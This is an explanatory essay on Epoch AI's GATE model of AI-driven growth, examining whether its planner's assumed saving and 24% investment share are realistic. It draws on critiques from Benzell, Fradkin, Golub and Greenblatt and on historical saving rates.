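Epoch AI's estimates are lower partly because they count only investment within the United States. To estimate how much spending on computers was for AI, Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend forward and attributed everything above it to AI. It then added data centre construction and networking equipment. This method could count some purchases of ordinary office computers as AI spending, or miss AI purchases that replaced other spending.

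This investment already shows up in American growth. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. Imports hold this contribution down because equipment made abroad adds nothing to domestic production. The estimate differs from GATE's 23% growth forecast because it measures growth from building data centres and buying computers and software, whereas nearly all of the growth in GATE would have to come from the work that AI systems do.

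## Do outside economists find the assumed saving realistic?

Few economists have published a view on how much GATE's planner saves. The most detailed criticism comes from Seth Benzell of Chapman University, who thinks a single world household is the wrong way to model saving. Others accept the planner as a starting point. The size of the sacrifice is unclear because it depends on what the planner cuts to free up 24% of world output for AI.

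### What the planner would have to cut

Epoch AI puts world saving at about 27% of output, which leaves 73% for consumption. The table uses GATE's starting values to illustrate three ways of finding the 24%, but its figures are not results from the model.

| What the planner cuts | Consumption | Ordinary investment | Stock of ordinary capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only consumption | 49% of output, down by a third | 27% of output | roughly constant |
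| Both equally | 61%, down by a sixth | 15% | shrinks about 3% a year |
| Only ordinary investment | 73%, unchanged | 3% | shrinks about 6% a year |

In the last case, the world would replace only about a ninth of the buildings and machines that wear out each year. If nothing else changed, this would reduce output by roughly 2% a year.

GATE tends to fund computing by cutting ordinary investment. In its launch post, Epoch AI wrote that resources move from conventional capital to computing, though it gave no figures for the split. This fits ordinary capital's low initial return of about 2%. The planner may therefore cut consumption by much less than the 24% suggests. But it would have to let much of the world's housing, transport and industry decay, and some of that capital is probably needed to build and power data centres. GATE can't capture this problem because it treats all ordinary capital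 as one stock.

### Benzell's case against a single household

Benzell and Fradkin (2025) discussed GATE in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, Justified Posteriors. Benzell called the treatment of saving and reinvestment the model's most important limitation. He had raised it with Tamay Besiroglu a year earlier.

His basic objection is that nobody makes saving decisions for the whole world. Countries disagree about where production should happen and how much to invest. People save or spend depending on their stage of life, and someone close to retirement has less reason to pay for automation that may arrive in twenty years.

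Benzell also expects people to save less if they think AI will soon make them rich. GATE's household does this too, but he suspects that the model understates the effect, perhaps by enough to leave the economy short of money for new technology. In this context he mentioned a paper that treats low interest rates as a sign that transformative AI isn't close. If people expected to become rich, they would save less and borrow more, pushing interest rates up. (An editor's note in the transcript gives a different title, but the description fits *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, which the show notes list.)

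Another objection is that income would shift to people who may have quite different saving habits. Workers now earn about two thirds of income and owners of capital about a third, but in GATE's scenario practically all of it would eventually go to owners. Benzell considers this shift more important than the preferences of an average household.

Saving also depends on how large a deficit governments run. Fradkin added that an economy with a state-led "Manhattan Project" for AI would have a very different investment rate from one without it. Benzell also worries about public finances during a rapid takeoff. Faster growth would bring in revenue, but governments might have to support people who lose their jobs or pay for an arms race while higher interest rates quickly raise the cost of their debt.

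Epoch AI concedes much of this in its paper. It lists differences in preferences among the things GATE leaves out, and says that using a planner, which assumes coordinated investment, may misrepresent the pace and pattern of AI progress. But GATE's household isn't especially patient. At a discount rate of 5%, it gives utility in twenty years less than 40% of the weight of utility today, which makes some allowance for people who won't live to see the benefits.

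### How automation could reduce saving

Benzell's concern about income comes partly from his own research. In *Robots Are Us* (2015), he, Kotlikoff and colleagues found that smart machines can, under some conditions, leave everyone worse off in the long run, because people who lose good jobs can't afford what the machines produce.

People work and save part of their wages when young, then live off those savings when old. If robots push wages down, the young save less, so the next generation has less capital to work with.

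Suppose the young save half of their wages and the old spend everything they have, including the capital itself. Capital can serve either as equipment or as robots that do the same work as people. Output is

Y = √(equipment × labour)

where labour includes the robots. Now suppose that robots are just good enough to be worth using, and then their productivity doubles. Output rises by 6% at first. But wages fall by 29%, so the young save 29% less and the capital stock shrinks by the same proportion. Output ends up 15% below where it started.

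Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, describe the same pattern, in which a temporary rise in output can give way to lower wages and consumption. *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times* makes the point that moving income from young to old tends to reduce national saving, because the young are net savers and the old mostly spend down their savings. The young get a higher return on their savings, which makes up for some of the lost wages.

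These results may not carry over to GATE. In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found that harm was more likely when the saving rate was already low. In some versions of their model, large innovations made people better off in the long run even though small ones made them worse off. Automating every task in the economy would be a very large innovation. Whether saving rises or falls also depends on who owns the machines. People who live mainly off capital tend to save a larger share of their income than people who live off wages, so automation could raise saving. Benzell himself allows for either outcome.

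His point about income also has little bearing on the first $25 trillion, because GATE's planner chooses that investment in 2025, before AI has moved much income from workers to owners. The shift would matter more for whether the economy keeps reinvesting once automation is well under way. For the first year, his stronger argument is that people who expect to be rich have less reason to save.

### Milder assessments

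Andrey Fradkin, Benzell's co-host, found the single household less troubling. He noted that macroeconomists use this simplification all the time, including in AI papers by Charles Jones that both hosts had found useful. He considered it inadequate but forgivable because he took GATE to be the first macroeconomic model to include effective compute.

Fradkin argued that companies that develop a widely useful technology usually receive only a fraction of its benefits and therefore invest too little. Benzell replied that competition can also waste money, because rival labs duplicate one another's training runs. He would divide GATE's training figures by five to account for five leading labs, though he thought this might delay progress by only a year. Fradkin guessed that the uncaptured benefits matter more than the duplication.

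If Fradkin is right, companies could be spending far less than the planner would, even if the planner's saving is reasonable. This would support Epoch's view that the world invests too little in AI.

Golub, in his review for Epoch, called the planner "a totally reasonable place to start" and didn't object to the amount it saves. But when he compares the planner to a market, he assumes that markets are sufficiently complete. Benzell's generations are one example of how markets can be incomplete, because people who are not yet born can't pay today's population to save more for them. A market may therefore save too little or too much.

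Golub mainly wanted Epoch to add taxes and subsidies to GATE, which he thought would be easy and could have large effects on timelines. For example, governments could subsidise investment that makes workers more productive relative to AI. He also noted that a race for a monopoly can work like a subsidy, because companies overinvest early to have a better chance of winning. He did not think it was obvious that companies do too little AI research, because they ignore the harm it might cause, such as political instability or a loss of control over weapons and biological hazards. A planner who counted these harms might invest much less.

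Epoch AI says users can already simulate some policies by limiting large training runs or taxing hardware. It leaves models with competing companies and market prices for later work.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the model, didn't discuss household saving. He thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how AI earns money that then pays for more chip factories. But he considered it far too conservative, because it seemed to leave out AI systems that are faster or better than people at research. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own expectations.

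If AI could improve itself quickly on existing hardware, the saving rate would matter less. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE practically rules this out. Users can make software improve by several orders of magnitude in a year, but only with settings that also make the world economy grow by more than 1,000% a year.

Later papers discuss GATE's growth forecasts more than the saving it assumes. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, for example, lists GATE among several works to compare with its "extreme change" scenario, in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030.

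### Would a higher η undo the result?

GATE's default value for risk aversion (η) is 1.45, though users can set it anywhere from 1 to 6. The default is below the American average of about 1.7 implied by the survey Epoch AI relied on. In Epoch's example, a household with an η of 2 would be indifferent between accepting and refusing a gamble with an equal chance of doubling its consumption or cutting it by a third. Epoch also cites a second survey, which found an average risk aversion of around 1 in economics but substantially higher values in finance.

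Epoch hasn't published results for other values of η, but its earlier formula for what a household would give up to have automation in 20 years instead of 30 gives a rough idea. With GATE's 5% discount rate, the answers are:

| η | Largest acceptable cut in consumption |
|---|---|
| 1.45, GATE's default | 34% |
| 1.7, the American average | 24% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 6, the highest GATE allows | 4% |

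A modest increase in η, from the default to 2, therefore halves the acceptable sacrifice. But even 4% of current consumption would be about $3 trillion a year, roughly ten times GATE's starting figure for actual AI spending. These figures are only upper limits.

Two things would soften the effect of a higher η in GATE itself. If the planner invested less, consumption would grow more slowly, which would lower the return that further investment had to earn. The planner could also fund AI investment more from ordinary capital and less from consumption. Raising η within the range of published estimates would probably lower AI investment considerably, but seems unlikely by itself to bring it down to its actual 2025 level.

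A country can also invest more than it saves by borrowing from abroad, but the world as a whole can't, and neither can GATE's planner. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a model in which consumers are not very willing to postpone consumption, yet AI companies still invest heavily because they can draw on money from abroad. In that model, average growth rises from 2% to 7%, while the risk-free interest rate rises by only half a percentage point.

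### Letting users set the saving rate

Benzell wants GATE to replace the household's choice with a saving rate that users set themselves, based on the research they find convincing. He argues that the welfare formula does little in the model except determine the saving rate, and that it does so in a confusing way.

This would make the assumption easier to see, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent the $25 trillion investment. At a fixed saving rate of 27%, the planner could still put 24% of output into AI and leave 3% for all other investment. To rule this out, users would also have to control how the planner divides its investment.

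An earlier model took a similar approach. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. His model assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of cognitive work, and that spending then grows faster. It doesn't calculate how much investment is worthwhile, and he has described the lack of investment incentives as a significant weakness.

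People can compare a preset path with real budgets and change it when companies spend more or less than expected. For forecasting the next few years, it therefore seems better grounded than GATE's planner, which starts at about 80 times actual spending. But modellers can't use it to judge whether more investment would be worthwhile, because they have already decided how much there will be. They also still have to make a difficult judgement elsewhere, such as in choosing the 6% threshold.

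Potlogea and Ho raise a related concern that the more restrictions they add to GATE to make its results less extreme, the more they risk forcing it to produce the result they want. A user who set a low saving rate because high growth seemed implausible would run the same risk. Offering GATE both with and without a user-set saving rate would at least show how much of its growth comes from the saving choice.

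### Have countries ever saved this much?

Individual countries have devoted similar shares of output to a single purpose or to investment in general. American military spending reached roughly 40% of output during the Second World War. China has invested over 40% of its output in most years since the mid-2000s, peaking at about 47%.

If GATE's planner took the whole 24% from consumption, total investment would be 51% of world output, more than China's peak. If it cut consumption and ordinary investment equally, the total would be 39%, which is high but within the range China has reached, so that level of saving is possible.

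The speed would be much more unusual, because GATE's planner would reorganise the whole world's investment in a year, without a war or a world government. China took about a decade to raise its investment share from around a third of output to its peak, and its government steered a lot of the money through state-owned banks and companies. The United States mobilised faster, but it was at war. Total consumption there hardly fell because the country still had idle workers and factories after the Depression. In Britain, which had less spare capacity, consumption fell by roughly 15%. These cases support Benzell's point that political decisions can change saving a great deal, but they give little reason to expect households to make such a change on their own.

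### How much is the future output worth?

Another objection is that GATE overstates what people would get in return for saving. The model has many tasks but only one consumption good, so more output always means more of everything people want. In reality, productivity has grown much faster in some industries than in others. Farming fell from about half of American output to a few per cent, largely because farmers became so productive that food got cheap. People spent the money this freed up on other things, such as health care and travel, where productivity rose more slowly.

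If AI followed this pattern, it might make some goods almost free while others remained scarce. Suppose people could have unlimited amounts of half of what they buy, but no more of the other half. If the two halves complement each other as strongly as tasks do in GATE, people would be about as well off as if they had 2.9 times as much of everything. With the default η, that gain is only 38% of the gain from unlimited consumption, so the planner would have much less reason to save.

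One reply is that GATE already includes a version of this problem in the bottlenecks between its tasks. Industries don't have to progress equally, as long as the slowest ones improve quickly enough. If AI could do all work, it could expand health care and construction as well as software. Someone in a farming society could have used the same objection to argue that economies would never grow by 3% a year.

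The reply is persuasive for goods that AI can produce, but some goods, such as Fradkin's example of beachfront property, may stay scarce even after full automation. People may also want a human teacher or performer, and they have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy.

GATE has an optional setting for resources in fixed supply, such as land, but gives them no role by default. Benzell suggested changing the formula so that these resources limit output more as everything else becomes plentiful. Epoch AI admits that its treatment of demand is simple and leaves out leisure and the way different goods complement each other. It says future versions may add complementary goods, which could make the bottlenecks more severe.
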